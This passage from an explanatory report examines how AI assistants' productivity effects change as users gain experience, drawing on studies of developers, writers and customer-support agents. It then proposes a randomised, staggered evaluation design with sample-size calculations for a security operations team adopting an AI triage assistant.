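Here θ is how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming code, and ρ reflects how easily extra code can replace human effort. The researchers' estimates imply a ρ of −3, so extra code replaces effort very poorly. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

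Releases are closer to real output than commits are, but people may not want what developers release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, most clearly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Some of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience, and the data do not show which. Internal company software does not appear in these marketplaces, so an employer would have to check whether anyone uses the extra programs its developers build.

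## Following new and experienced users over time: customer support and science communication

The Cursor study followed projects, so its researchers could not tell whether individual developers had lost interest or had learned where the tool helped. Two other studies followed individuals as they got used to an AI tool. In one, 12 researchers rated a writing tool after each session for three weeks. The other measured the output of thousands of customer-support agents for months before and after some of them got an AI assistant.

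### Ten sessions with a writing tool

Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, studied a small science communication task, writing the opening post of a Twitter thread that explains a technical topic to the public. Scientists find this hard because they have to drop the jargon and think of an everyday example. The tool in the study ran on GPT-4 and split the job into seven steps, such as listing familiar examples of the topic and turning one of them into an anecdote. At each step the user could accept, edit or regenerate the text. They could also rewrite the prompt that the tool sent to GPT-4.

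In an earlier study, ten people found the same workflow less demanding than writing with only a web search, but they used it for a single hour, when it was new to them. Long and colleagues therefore asked 12 computer-science researchers, most of them doctoral students, to write ten openings each over three weeks. Each session took about 20 minutes and ended with a survey with ratings from 1 to 7.

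To compare ratings before and after the tool became familiar, the researchers interviewed participants after the seventh and tenth sessions, asking whether they now fully understood the workflow and, if so, in which session that had happened. Eleven of the twelve named a session between the third and the sixth, with an average of 4.27 sessions, or about 1.4 hours of use. The other participant, who worked on theoretical topics with few everyday examples, never felt familiar with the tool.

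Participants said that at first they explored and mostly went along with what the tool offered. Later they could predict its output, knew which steps to skip and had a fixed routine. Their average rating of its usefulness rose from 5.47 to 6.32 out of seven. The researchers call this a 12.1% improvement because the increase of 0.85 points is 12.1% of seven. The increase is about 16% of the earlier rating.

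Ratings of the seven steps did not change significantly, while ratings for editing prompts and for bookmarking good results rose. People had learned to ask for 20 examples instead of five, or for text aimed at teenagers. If the early ratings had mainly reflected excitement, they should have fallen as the tool became familiar, so this is evidence against a novelty effect in this group. Participants' behaviour is further evidence, because the tool also offered a complete opening in one step, but they settled for it in only 13 of 120 sessions.

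The true rise is probably smaller than 0.85 points. Long and colleagues counted all ten sessions of the person who never became familiar with the tool as "before", and the published averages imply that this person's ratings were much lower than the others'. If this person's ratings averaged 4 and every survey counted equally, the other eleven people's ratings rose by only about 0.5 points. Sorting the ratings by date largely avoids this problem, because nearly the same people are in every average. The average usefulness rating rose slightly from 5.82 in the first session to 6.03 in the second week, then levelled off at 6.06 in the third.

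All of these figures are opinions. Participants also rated their later openings as more relatable and more likely to spark curiosity, but nobody else rated them. The researchers logged how long each session took, yet their evidence of faster work is participants' ratings of how rushed they felt. Participants were paid to finish all ten sessions, so the study can't show whether they would have kept using the tool by choice. Part of the improvement may also have come from practice at writing openings, which the study can't rule out without a group that wrote ten unaided.

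### Support agents who got the tool at different times

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) measured output directly and on a much larger scale. They studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted 40 minutes. An AI assistant read the chat as it happened, suggested replies and linked to relevant documentation. The agent could use, change or ignore the suggestions. The supplier had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

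The company gave agents access mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, which only two people ran, and the budget covered a limited number of agents. Colleagues on the same team therefore got the assistant in different months. In the average team, 5% of agents had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021.

Managers did not choose at random which agents got the assistant first. Agents who later got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. With the assistant, they resolved 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would suggest a gain of 47%, but part of that difference existed before they got the assistant.

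The researchers instead used difference-in-differences:

issues resolved per hour = αᵢ + δₜ + τ(months in the job) + β · (agent i has the assistant in month t)

Here αᵢ is the agent's usual level, δₜ is the change shared by all agents in that month, τ is the improvement that comes from time in the job, and β is the effect of the assistant. Agents without the assistant also improved, from about 1.8 issues an hour when they started to about 2.5 after eight to ten months, so without τ the estimate would count some of that ordinary learning as a gain from AI. The estimated effect was 0.47 issues an hour without αᵢ and τ, 0.37 with αᵢ added, and 0.30 with both, which is a gain of 15%.

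The familiar 15% gain comes from an ordinary regression, which can mislead when groups start at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with four methods designed for staggered rollouts and found gains of between 0.22 and 0.58 issues an hour, or roughly 11% to 29%. They describe the results as similar, and all are clearly positive, but the range is wide. In an August 2020 pilot, a lottery gave access to about half of some 50 agents, but the records do not identify the agents who lost. The researchers could therefore compare the 22 winners only with everyone else who lacked the tool, and found a gain of about 10%.

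Average quality changed little. The share of chats that solved the customer's problem rose by 1.3 percentage points and customer satisfaction was nearly unchanged, and neither change was significant. Some subcontractors did not record quality consistently, so the main quality measure covers only about 56% of the monthly records.

### Who gained, and who got slightly worse

| Agents | Extra issues resolved per hour |
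|---|---|
| All | 0.30 |
| Least skilled fifth | 0.53 |
| Most skilled fifth | 0.02* |
| Less than one month in the job | 0.71 |
| One to two months | 0.39 |
| Three to six months | 0.36 |
| Seven to twelve months | 0.34 |
| More than a year | 0.03* |

*\*Not significant at the 5% level. The researchers measured skill by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before the agent got the assistant.*

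The least skilled agents resolved 36% more issues an hour, and agents in their first month gained the most in absolute terms. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months in the job, a rate that agents without it took most of a year to reach. The most likely reason is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. After the rollout, the wording of weaker agents' chats became more like that of stronger agents.

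The average gain therefore depends on the mix of new and experienced staff. On these figures, a team with two people who have just started and eight who have been there for more than a year would gain about 0.16 issues an hour on average, roughly half the headline result.

Once they had the assistant, the best agents solved the customer's problem in a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions distracted them, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action*, which reports a customer-service experiment at Alibaba, also found that top performers gave worse service with an AI assistant. They spent longer in other customers' chats before returning to each one, and this time away rose by 31% in the stage where the agent confirms that the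 problem is solved. The researchers only conjecture that the longer absences caused the worse service, but this would explain how a tool that saves an expert's effort could leave customers waiting.

### The gain over months of access

The researchers estimated the effect separately for each month since an agent got the assistant. Output rose in the first month, rose slightly further in the second, and then stayed level to the end of the data, five months after the month of access. A novelty effect would have produced a peak and a decline, as in the Cursor projects. The company measured output by its own count of solved problems, so agents could not have raised it by reporting that they enjoyed the assistant.

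The level line could overstate how well the gains lasted. Support agents change jobs often, and those who found the assistant useless may have been more likely to leave, so the later months would include a larger share of agents who gained. Half a year is also too short to rule out a slow decline.

Use of the assistant kept growing while the gain stayed level. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received. The most reluctant third followed fewer than 20% in their first month, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. Output rose about 25% for the fifth of agents who followed the most suggestions in the first month and 10% for the fifth who followed the fewest. These groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that following suggestions caused the larger gain.

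The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although they were no more productive with the assistant and the quality of their work had slipped. A manager looking at their usage data would have concluded that sceptics were coming to value the tool. Convenience use would produce this pattern, which was visible only in the quality measures.

### When the system went down

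*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that most productivity studies measure people only while the tool is present, and names the customer-support study as an exception. The AI assistant in that study sometimes failed for minutes or hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without any suggestions jumped from the normal 30 to 40% to almost 100%. Agents kept working during these failures, so their work showed what they could do without the assistant after weeks or months of having it.

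During outages, agents' chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. If the agents had come to depend on it, their chats should have taken at least as long as before. The timing of the outages is more informative than this average. Agents who lost the assistant one month after getting it were hardly faster than they had been originally, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster, which suggests that they had learned from it.

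The researchers split the agents by how many suggestions they had followed in their first month. The most compliant third were faster during outages, while the least compliant third were no faster, even after long access. This fits the idea that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer responds, although agents who try suggestions may also be quicker learners.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Large outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. They show agents saving more time without the assistant (15 to 25%) than with it (10 to 15%), which probably reflects noise or a different mix of chats during outages. Some outages spared agents who had logged in before the crash, so some of the "outage" chats may have included suggestions. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the problem, so they could measure only its length. Agents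 under pressure may have ended chats sooner and left more customers without an answer.

Learning also changes what evaluators can infer about a tool's value from an outage. Suppose two agents each took 40 minutes per chat before they had an assistant and take 35 minutes with it.

| | Before | With the assistant | During an outage | Gain since before | Gap between having it and losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
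| Agent who learned from it | 40 min | 35 min | 36 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| Agent who came to depend on it | 40 min | 35 min | 45 min | 5 min | 10 min |

Both agents gained the same five minutes. Someone who saw only the last two stages would think the assistant was nearly useless to one agent and twice as valuable as it really was to the other. Evaluators who use an outage to measure gains therefore also need a baseline from before the rollout, as the support study had.

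Other experiments have found dependence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which ran randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people, those who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The support agents used their tool for months, had to keep real customers happy, and still ran the conversations themselves. Those differences may explain the opposite results, but no study has tested which one matters.

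People who are asked to stop using AI can save hard problems for later, but the support agents could not, because the outage was unplanned and the system assigned them whichever customer was next. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without language models. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and others accepted lower standards in their writing. Comparing their speed only on the tasks they finished would therefore underestimate how much the tools helped, and a planned switch-off period can lead to the same error. The participants also often underestimated how long work would take without AI, whereas METR's developers had overestimated it, so guesses about unaided work can be wrong in either direction.

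### Experience in the job and experience with the tool

"Experienced users" can mean people who know the work or people who know the tool. In the support study, the gain fell from 0.71 issues an hour for people new to the job to almost nothing for those with more than a year in it. After the first two months with the tool, further use hardly changed the gain.

The table below shows what an evaluator learns by comparing the tool's measured gain in two groups of users.

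| | Both groups have the same job experience | The groups differ in job experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Both have had the tool equally long** | Differences between people or tasks, such as skill in using AI | Whether the gain depends on knowing the job |
| **One has had the tool longer** | Whether the gain grows or fades with familiarity | A mixture that nobody can separate |

The comparison of new and long-serving support agents belongs at the top right, as do Microsoft's security trials, in which novices gained mostly accuracy and professionals mostly speed. The month-by-month estimates belong at the bottom left because the researchers adjusted for time in the job. *Not Just Novelty* belongs at the bottom right. By the third week, its participants had more practice both with the tool and at writing openings, and the study's design cannot separate the two effects.

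*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. AI raised performance on average, but neither university grades nor prior knowledge of the subject predicted who gained. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them did. People who lacked that skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Months of access are therefore only a rough measure of skill, since a support agent who has ignored the assistant for five months has had very little practice.

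The same person can also be a novice at one part of the job and an expert at another. In the support study, the assistant shortened chats by 15% on the kinds of problem an agent saw least often and by 10% on those the agent saw most often. An evaluator with only a few long-serving staff can still learn something about job experience by sorting their work into familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

### Newer tools and longer-standing users

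The support assistant ran on GPT-3 and appeared about two years before ChatGPT. It offered no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Current models handle far more topics and can do much of the work themselves, so the near-zero gain for experts and the size of the gain for newcomers may no longer hold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their results to other tools and occupations.

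It is unclear whether better tools and more practised users have raised the measured gains. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines studies of programming from 2022 to 2025. When the researchers added the studies in order of publication, the pooled gain settled at 0.33 standard deviations and did not rise as models improved. A gain of that size means a typical programmer with AI would outperform about 63% of those without it. The researchers infer that the main driver of the gain may be neither the power of the model nor users' AI skills.

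However, a running average is slow to show a change. If 30 studies average 0.33 and five newer ones average 0.60, the combined figure rises only to 0.37. The studies also end in 2025, before the agents that METR's developers were reluctant to give up in 2026. METR's returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster with it, but they had better models and another year of practice, so their results can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of practice.

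*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* reports ratings from office workers that resemble those in *Not Just Novelty*. The workers saw more benefit in Copilot as they gained experience, but their ratings of its technical reliability hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the workers had become better at fitting the tool into their work, while the tool itself seemed much the same to them.

Anthropic (2026) analysed the largest recent dataset, a million conversations with its Claude models from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after they also adjusted for the model, country and type of use. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so these figures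 don't measure finished work.

The researchers think people may be learning by doing, but they warn that early users may have been more skilled from the start and that the data leave out everyone who gave up. Dropout could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 80% of their conversations while the other half succeed in 60%. The average is 70%. Six months later, 40 of the stronger users and 20 of the weaker ones remain, and their average is 73%, although nobody has improved. Following the same accounts from their first week, including those that go quiet, would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

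## Adding the missing measures to a security team's evaluation

Following the same people from their first day with a tool separates learning from dropout, but it does not show whether their work is better than it would have been without the tool. A team like eSentire's, with 45 analysts, a full usage log and no performance records, also needs to record how long tasks take, count mistakes and include some colleagues who do not have the assistant yet for comparison. All of this is easy to set up before the launch and hard to reconstruct afterwards.

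One workable design takes ten months and divides the analysts by lottery into three groups of 15.

| Group | Months 1–2 | Months 3–5 | Months 6–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | No assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant, with one week off each |
| Middle | No assistant | No assistant | Assistant | Assistant, with one week off each |
| Waiting | No assistant | No assistant | No assistant | No assistant (access follows in month 11) |

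### A clock, a second opinion and reopened tickets

The first measure is triage time, which runs from the start of triage to the end of the analysis. Casoria and colleagues take their definitions from a framework that many security centres use, where this is called the time to analyse. The framework has a separate measure for the time to pick-up, which runs from the detection of an alert to the start of triage. An assistant can shorten triage time directly, whereas the wait before pick-up depends mostly on how many alerts arrive and how many people are on shift.

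Some platforms already record the necessary times. Expel's *Performance SOC metrics, part 1* explains that the company can look up when an alert arrived, when an analyst started on it and when the analyst closed it. The South Florida centre had no such start time for tickets handled by hand. A "take ticket" button that an analyst must press before the details open would supply one, with or without an assistant. The software can pause the clock when the analyst opens another ticket. The recorded times will still include phone calls and coffee breaks, but this applies to all three groups. The queue should also assign tickets in order of arrival, so that nobody can save the easy ones for the assistant.

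The second measure is an error rate. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel randomly picks 20 of its roughly 500 daily alerts and has someone check how each was handled against a fixed sheet. The day fails if the check finds more than four defects. This rule is useful for spotting a bad day, but it is far too lenient to measure a tool's effect. A team that made mistakes on 10% of its alerts would still pass on about 96% of days. An evaluator should keep the daily sample and add up the mistakes over months.

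Expel's sheet mainly checks whether the analyst followed the right process. An evaluation also needs to measure whether the verdict was right, which takes a blind review. Someone removes the analyst's name, the date and any text the assistant wrote. The reviewer then investigates the raw alert and reaches a verdict before seeing the original one. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a third person should settle every disagreement without knowing which verdict was whose. If analysts and reviewers each get 2% of cases wrong independently, they will disagree on about 4%, and the reviewer will be wrong in half of those cases.

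Counting reopened tickets takes much less work than the blind review. The ticketing system can count how many closed tickets someone reopens within, say, 14 days, and how often the same computer raises a related alert in that time. The window must be the same for every ticket, or the latest ones will look best because there has been less time for problems to reappear. Alibaba used a similar measure in *Generative AI in Action*, counting customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Customers gave higher ratings when agents had the AI assistant, but they returned just as often, so a satisfaction survey alone would have suggested a bigger improvement. Reopened tickets only reveal mistakes that somebody notices, so counting them can't replace the blind review.

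### Two months of baseline and a lottery for the order

The team should run all three measures for two months before anyone gets the assistant. People may work differently when measurement begins, so discarding the first two weeks is sensible. The remaining weeks give a baseline for each analyst and show how much ticket times vary, which the team needs for the sample-size calculation. The baseline is useful even if a lottery decides who gets the assistant. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* used random assignment and still found that pre-launch records greatly improved precision.

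The lottery should run separately among new and long-serving analysts so that each 15-person group gets a proportional share of both. Support agents' gains depended heavily on how long they had been in the job, and in groups this small, chance could easily put most of the newcomers in one. Assigning whole shifts instead of individuals would stop colleagues from sharing logins and tips across groups, but 45 people might form only nine shifts, too few for a reliable comparison.

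Medical researchers call a staggered rollout in random order a stepped-wedge trial. They use it when, for example, a hospital cannot introduce a new treatment on every ward at once. Such trials usually end with everyone treated. As *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026) points out, the last period then has no untreated comparison, even though it is the only period that shows the longest exposure. The Waiting group avoids this problem, but 15 people have to wait ten months.

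The analysis needs to allow the assistant's effect to change with length of use. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, showed that when a standard model assumes a constant effect but the effect changes, the model's single estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure. The weight on the longest exposure is negative.

For three groups that start in successive periods, with no waiting group and many tickets per analyst, their formula gives weights of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Suppose the assistant saves 1 minute per ticket in an analyst's first period with access, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. The estimate is 1.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.3, so a tool that always saved time would appear to add 1.3 minutes to each ticket. This error comes from the forbidden comparisons that also distorted the ordinary regression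 in the Cursor study. Estimating the effect separately for each month since access, then averaging the results, avoids it.

### New and experienced users in the same week

Web companies faced effects that change over time long before chatbots. Google's advertising team wanted to know whether showing more adverts would gradually teach people to ignore them. The usual test shows a new version of a page to one random group of users and the old version to another. Over several months, the gap between the groups can change because users have changed or because of something else, such as the season or another site update. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report that they found it basically impossible to remove these other changes by statistical modelling.

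After showing two groups of users different versions for months, the researchers showed both groups the same one. Any gap that remained had to come from what the users had experienced before. This gave an answer only at the end, so they added another comparison. Each day they took a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old version, showed them the new one, and compared them with users who had seen the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same page on the same day and differed only in their history. These studies typically lasted about three months, and their results led Google to cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

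A security team can't draw fresh newcomers every day, because analysts who have used an assistant for a month are no longer newcomers, but it can use a simpler form of the Google design. *Novelty and Primacy*, a 2021 Microsoft paper by Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, describes the smallest form, in which one group gets the new version at once, another gets it later and a third never does. The 45 analysts follow the same plan. In month 6, the Early group is in its fourth month with the assistant, the Middle group is in its first, and the Waiting group has no access. If the supplier releases a better model that week, both groups with access get it, so the difference between them still reflects experience.

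Plotting the whole team's results by calendar month would not work, because each month would mix newcomers with experienced users, as eSentire's query totals did. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that this mixing prevents even a day-by-day trend from showing the size of a novelty effect.

Middle-group analysts may have spent three months watching Early colleagues use the assistant. If so, they are not really new to it, and the comparison will make the benefit of experience look too small. Improving the training between the two launches can also distort the comparison, so both groups should get the same course.

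### What a falling, rising or flat effect means

The table shows three possible results in month 6, after adjustment for each group's baseline. The figures are typical minutes per ticket.

| Effect by time since access | Waiting group | Middle group (first month) | Early group (fourth month) | Saving when new | Saving later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 20 | 16 | 19 | 4 min | 1 min |
| Rising | 20 | 19 | 16 | 1 min | 4 min |
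| Flat | 20 | 17 | 17 | 3 min | 3 min |

A falling effect is characteristic of novelty, and the team should base its decision on the later saving of 1 minute, not the early saving of 4. But confusion that fades can also cause a falling effect. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's news page in which a new button opened a different mail program. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, then the difference shrank day by day. They believe confused users kept clicking until they learned what the button now did. Microsoft stopped the test early. An AI assistant could produce a similar burst of activity if analysts at first query it three times for every answer.

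A rising effect suggests learning, which web researchers call a primacy effect when it shows up as growing engagement. But the cause may be wider use, as with Security Copilot's adopters. The evaluator can check by plotting the saving alongside the share of tickets on which the Early group used the assistant. If both double, wider use explains the rise. If the saving grows while use stays level, people are probably learning.

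A flat effect is the best basis for a forecast, because next year will probably resemble this one. But the effect may be flat at zero, or it may combine a fall and a rise that cancel out. The evaluator should plot the same curve for errors, since analysts who trust the assistant more each month could save a steady 3 minutes while checking its work less.

### Weeks without the assistant

In months 9 and 10, a lottery assigns each of the 30 analysts with access one week without the assistant, so about four are working without it at any time. This shows how much the assistant helps people who are used to it.

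Randomly assigning weeks separately for each person matters because switching the assistant on and off for the whole team would produce only eight weekly assignments in two months, however many thousands of tickets the analysts closed. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such on-off designs can yield many observations but few independent assignments, so the number of observations alone is a poor guide to how much they can detect.

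One period can also affect the next. In the first hours of a week without the assistant, an analyst may still be finishing tickets that the assistant had begun. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, show that this carry-over causes considerable bias and that excluding a settling-in period after each switch reduces it. Dropping the first day after each switch would probably be enough here.

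A week off, like an outage, measures the difference between how analysts perform with the assistant and how they perform after losing it. This difference overstates the gain since before the launch if analysts' own skills have weakened, as happened to people who lost their AI help in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. To check for this, compare analysts in their week off with the Waiting group, relative to their own baselines. If they are slower than the Waiting group, they have come to depend on the assistant, and if they are faster, they have learned from it.

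People can undermine a switch-off by postponing work until the tool returns, as volunteers did in a study by Oh and colleagues. Assigning tickets in order of arrival makes this harder, and the evaluator should also count the tickets still open at the end of the week. The team should agree on the weeks without the assistant before the launch, because METR's experience suggests that people who have grown attached to AI may refuse to work without it. An analyst facing a serious attack must be free to switch the assistant back on. The evaluator should record this but still count the week as one without the assistant, because dropping the hardest weeks would bias the comparison.

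### How many tickets a speed measurement needs

Ticket times are very uneven, so an evaluator works with their logarithms, as Bono and colleagues did for Microsoft. The usual formula for the number of tickets in each of two groups is:

n per group = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of log time and δ is the logarithm of the ratio the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

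A σ of 0.8 is a reasonable starting assumption. It means that if a typical ticket takes 10 minutes, about two thirds of tickets take between 4.5 and 22 minutes. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the middle half of each of the three main users' ticket times implies a σ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For a 10% saving, δ is ln 0.9, or about −0.105, so n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0111, or about 900.

| True saving | Tickets needed per group |
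|---|---|
| 5% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 20% | 200 |
| 30% | 80 |

Detecting a saving half as large takes roughly four times as many tickets. The team should therefore decide in advance on the smallest saving that would justify the cost of the assistant and plan the number of tickets around it.

These figures apply if a coin flip decides for each ticket whether the analyst may use the assistant. METR did this with programming tasks, but its developers came to resent the coin flip, and an analyst who has learned something from the assistant on one ticket will use it on the next. Randomising whole analysts avoids both problems and costs a great deal of precision, because tickets from the same person resemble one another. The required number grows by the factor

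1 + (m − 1) ρ

where m is the number of tickets per analyst and ρ is the correlation between two tickets by the same analyst. With 40 tickets each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. A 10% saving then takes about 4,400 tickets per group, which means 111 analysts in each group. The team has 45 in total. Even a 20% saving would take 25 analysts per group, slightly more than it has.

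Collecting more tickets from the same people hardly helps, because there are too few analysts. The baseline makes the design workable. An analyst who is always quick will be quick in both periods, so comparing each person's times with their own earlier ones removes the lasting differences between people. If the baseline contains as many tickets per analyst as the later period, the factor falls from 4.9 to 2 × (1 − ρ), or 1.8, and it no longer grows with the number of tickets. The table shows the smallest saving that a comparison of two groups of 22 could reliably detect.

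| Tickets per analyst in each period | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21% | 13% |
| 200 | 20% | 6% |

With three groups of 15 analysts, detecting a 10% difference between any two groups takes about 110 tickets per analyst in each period. A team that handled 500 alerts a day, like Expel, would average 11 per analyst and reach that total in about ten days. A quiet university centre might need most of a year.

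These baseline figures are all a best case because they assume that the gaps between analysts stay the same and that the assistant helps everybody equally. The support agents' results show how wrong the second assumption can be. Collecting at least twice the calculated number leaves a sensible margin.

The comparison of new and experienced users needs particular care because it measures a change in the saving rather than the saving itself. If the assistant saves 20% when new and 10% three months later, about 90 tickets per analyst in each period are enough to detect the drop. If the saving falls from 12% to 10%, the same test needs about 2,400. There may therefore be a small decline even when the result looks flat, so the evaluator should report how large a decline the data can rule out.

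A small team can detect smaller changes by dropping the Middle group and using a method proposed by Sadeghi and colleagues, which tracks how the gap between a treated and an untreated group changes over time. But if something else alters the tool's effect over the same months, such as a new model, that change will look like learning or fading. For assistants that change every few months, the Middle group is probably worth keeping.

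### Why mistakes are harder to measure than speed

For a rate, such as the share of tickets with a wrong verdict, the formula becomes:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 reviewed tickets per group. Detecting a 5% saving in time takes as many, but software records times automatically, whereas an expert has to redo each ticket to check for errors. The 7,600 tickets for two groups would take more than a year at 20 reviews a day, and nearly 1,300 hours of skilled work at 10 minutes each. Similarity between tickets from the same analyst would raise the number needed.

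The team has the capacity to look for larger changes. Reviewing 20 tickets a day for 60 days gives 600 tickets per group, enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%. If the review finds no difference, the team can conclude only that errors have probably not more than doubled, which may not be reassuring enough for security work.

Even 7,600 reviews would reveal almost nothing about missed attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues linked only 0.01% of the alerts at one American research centre to successful attacks, so a sample of that size would contain less than one such alert on average. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the four years they studied left no trace in the network alerts, so reviewing tickets could not have found them.

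Planted cases work much better for this purpose. The team adds realistic test attacks to the queue and counts how many each group misses. About 37 planted cases per group, or two or three per analyst in groups of 15, are enough to detect a difference as large as the one Bono found in missed phishing attacks (46% against 17%). Detecting a rise from 17% to 25% would take about 400 per group. Analysts should know that test cases exist, but not which tickets they are. The team should put deliberately false assistant verdicts only on planted tickets, because a false verdict on a real alert could help an attacker.

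### Analysts who avoid the assistant, and those who already use another

Some Early-group analysts will hardly use the assistant, but the evaluator should still count all their tickets in the Early group. Dropping them would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed, because the remaining Early analysts would all have chosen to use the assistant, while the comparison group would include both keen and reluctant analysts. Statisticians call the effect of being offered access, regardless of use, the intention-to-treat effect. The manager can use it to estimate what would happen if the team bought the assistant and offered it to everyone.

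The evaluator estimates a tool's effect on its users by dividing the effect of access by the rate of use. At Alibaba, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, and agents used its suggestions in 28.7% of their chats on an average day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 4%, close to the researchers' estimate of 4.1%. The researchers also checked whether access alone had an effect, and found no significant change in results among the 17.9% of agents who never used the assistant.

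Low use also makes the effect harder to detect. If the assistant saves 15% on a ticket and analysts use it on 40% of tickets, the saving across the whole group is 6%. Detecting 6% takes about seven times as many tickets as detecting 15%. When analysts close a ticket without the assistant, an occasional one-click question can help explain why, with the options "not needed", "tried it, no help", "don't trust it for this" and "not allowed to share the data". The answers distinguish analysts who considered the assistant and rejected it from those who avoided it.

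Analysts in the Waiting group may use other AI assistants on a personal phone or in a browser tab. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway, and both groups could use other tools such as ChatGPT. Suppose Waiting analysts use a public chatbot on 30% of their tickets and save 15% of the time on each, or 4.5% overall. Early analysts use the official assistant on 40% of theirs and save 6% overall. The measured difference is then less than 2%, although AI is saving both groups time.

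That small difference is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to pay for the official assistant, because it measures what the assistant adds to the tools people already use. A safer place for customer data may also justify the cost by itself. But a manager would be wrong to conclude from the small difference that AI does nothing for triage. To find out whether people are already using other AI tools, the team can ask everyone the same anonymous question each month, starting in the baseline period, about which AI tools they used at work. It can also count visits to AI sites from work computers by group, without names. Both methods will miss some use. Analysts who expect a reprimand for using a chatbot will not mention it, so the team needs to promise that answers have no consequences.

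### Being timed

Analysts have good reason to dislike a system that times every ticket and logs every question to an assistant. Casoria and colleagues cite studies in which researchers worked inside security centres and traced the difficulty of measuring this work to a mismatch between what analysts value and what managers measure. Worried analysts also produce bad data, because some will rush tickets and some will use the assistant just to be seen using it, as employees did at Amazon.

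The evaluation needs only averages for groups of 15, not a ranking of individuals. The team can therefore give the named records to someone outside the analysts' line of management, publish only group results, set a date for deleting the rest, and put in writing that no figure will enter a performance review. Before the baseline starts, analysts should see which times will be recorded and be able to suggest changes, since they know for which tickets the recorded times will be misleading. Blind review also protects analysts, because a reviewer who doesn't know whose ticket it is can't report them.

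Under these promises, managers can't see individual results, so they can't use them to offer training to the analyst who needs it most. A separate, voluntary coaching scheme can meet that need without turning the evaluation into an appraisal.

### When the team cannot randomise anything

Many teams will think about measurement only after everyone has the assistant, but they can still recover some timing data from old records. The ticketing system usually has the time when an analyst took or first edited a ticket and the time it closed. If it lacks a start time, the search logs may show when the analyst first looked up the address in the alert. To check these substitutes, the team can record true start times for a few weeks and compare the two on the same tickets. If the reconstructed handling times average 4 minutes too short both with and without the assistant, the error barely affects the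 comparison. If they are too short only with the assistant, perhaps because it now does the first lookup, the comparison will misstate the saving.

The team can also estimate the error rate from before the launch if the logs behind old tickets still exist. A reviewer can recheck a random sample of those tickets, mixed with recent ones and with the dates removed.

The missing comparison group is harder to fix. The best substitute is work that the assistant could not have affected. If the assistant can query network logs but not email, tickets about suspicious emails should reflect the same changes in staffing and workload as network tickets, but not the assistant's effect. Suppose the time for network tickets fell by 15% after the launch and the time for email tickets fell by 5%. The gap of about 10% is a better estimate of that effect than the 15%, provided the times for both kinds of ticket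 had followed similar trends in the months before.

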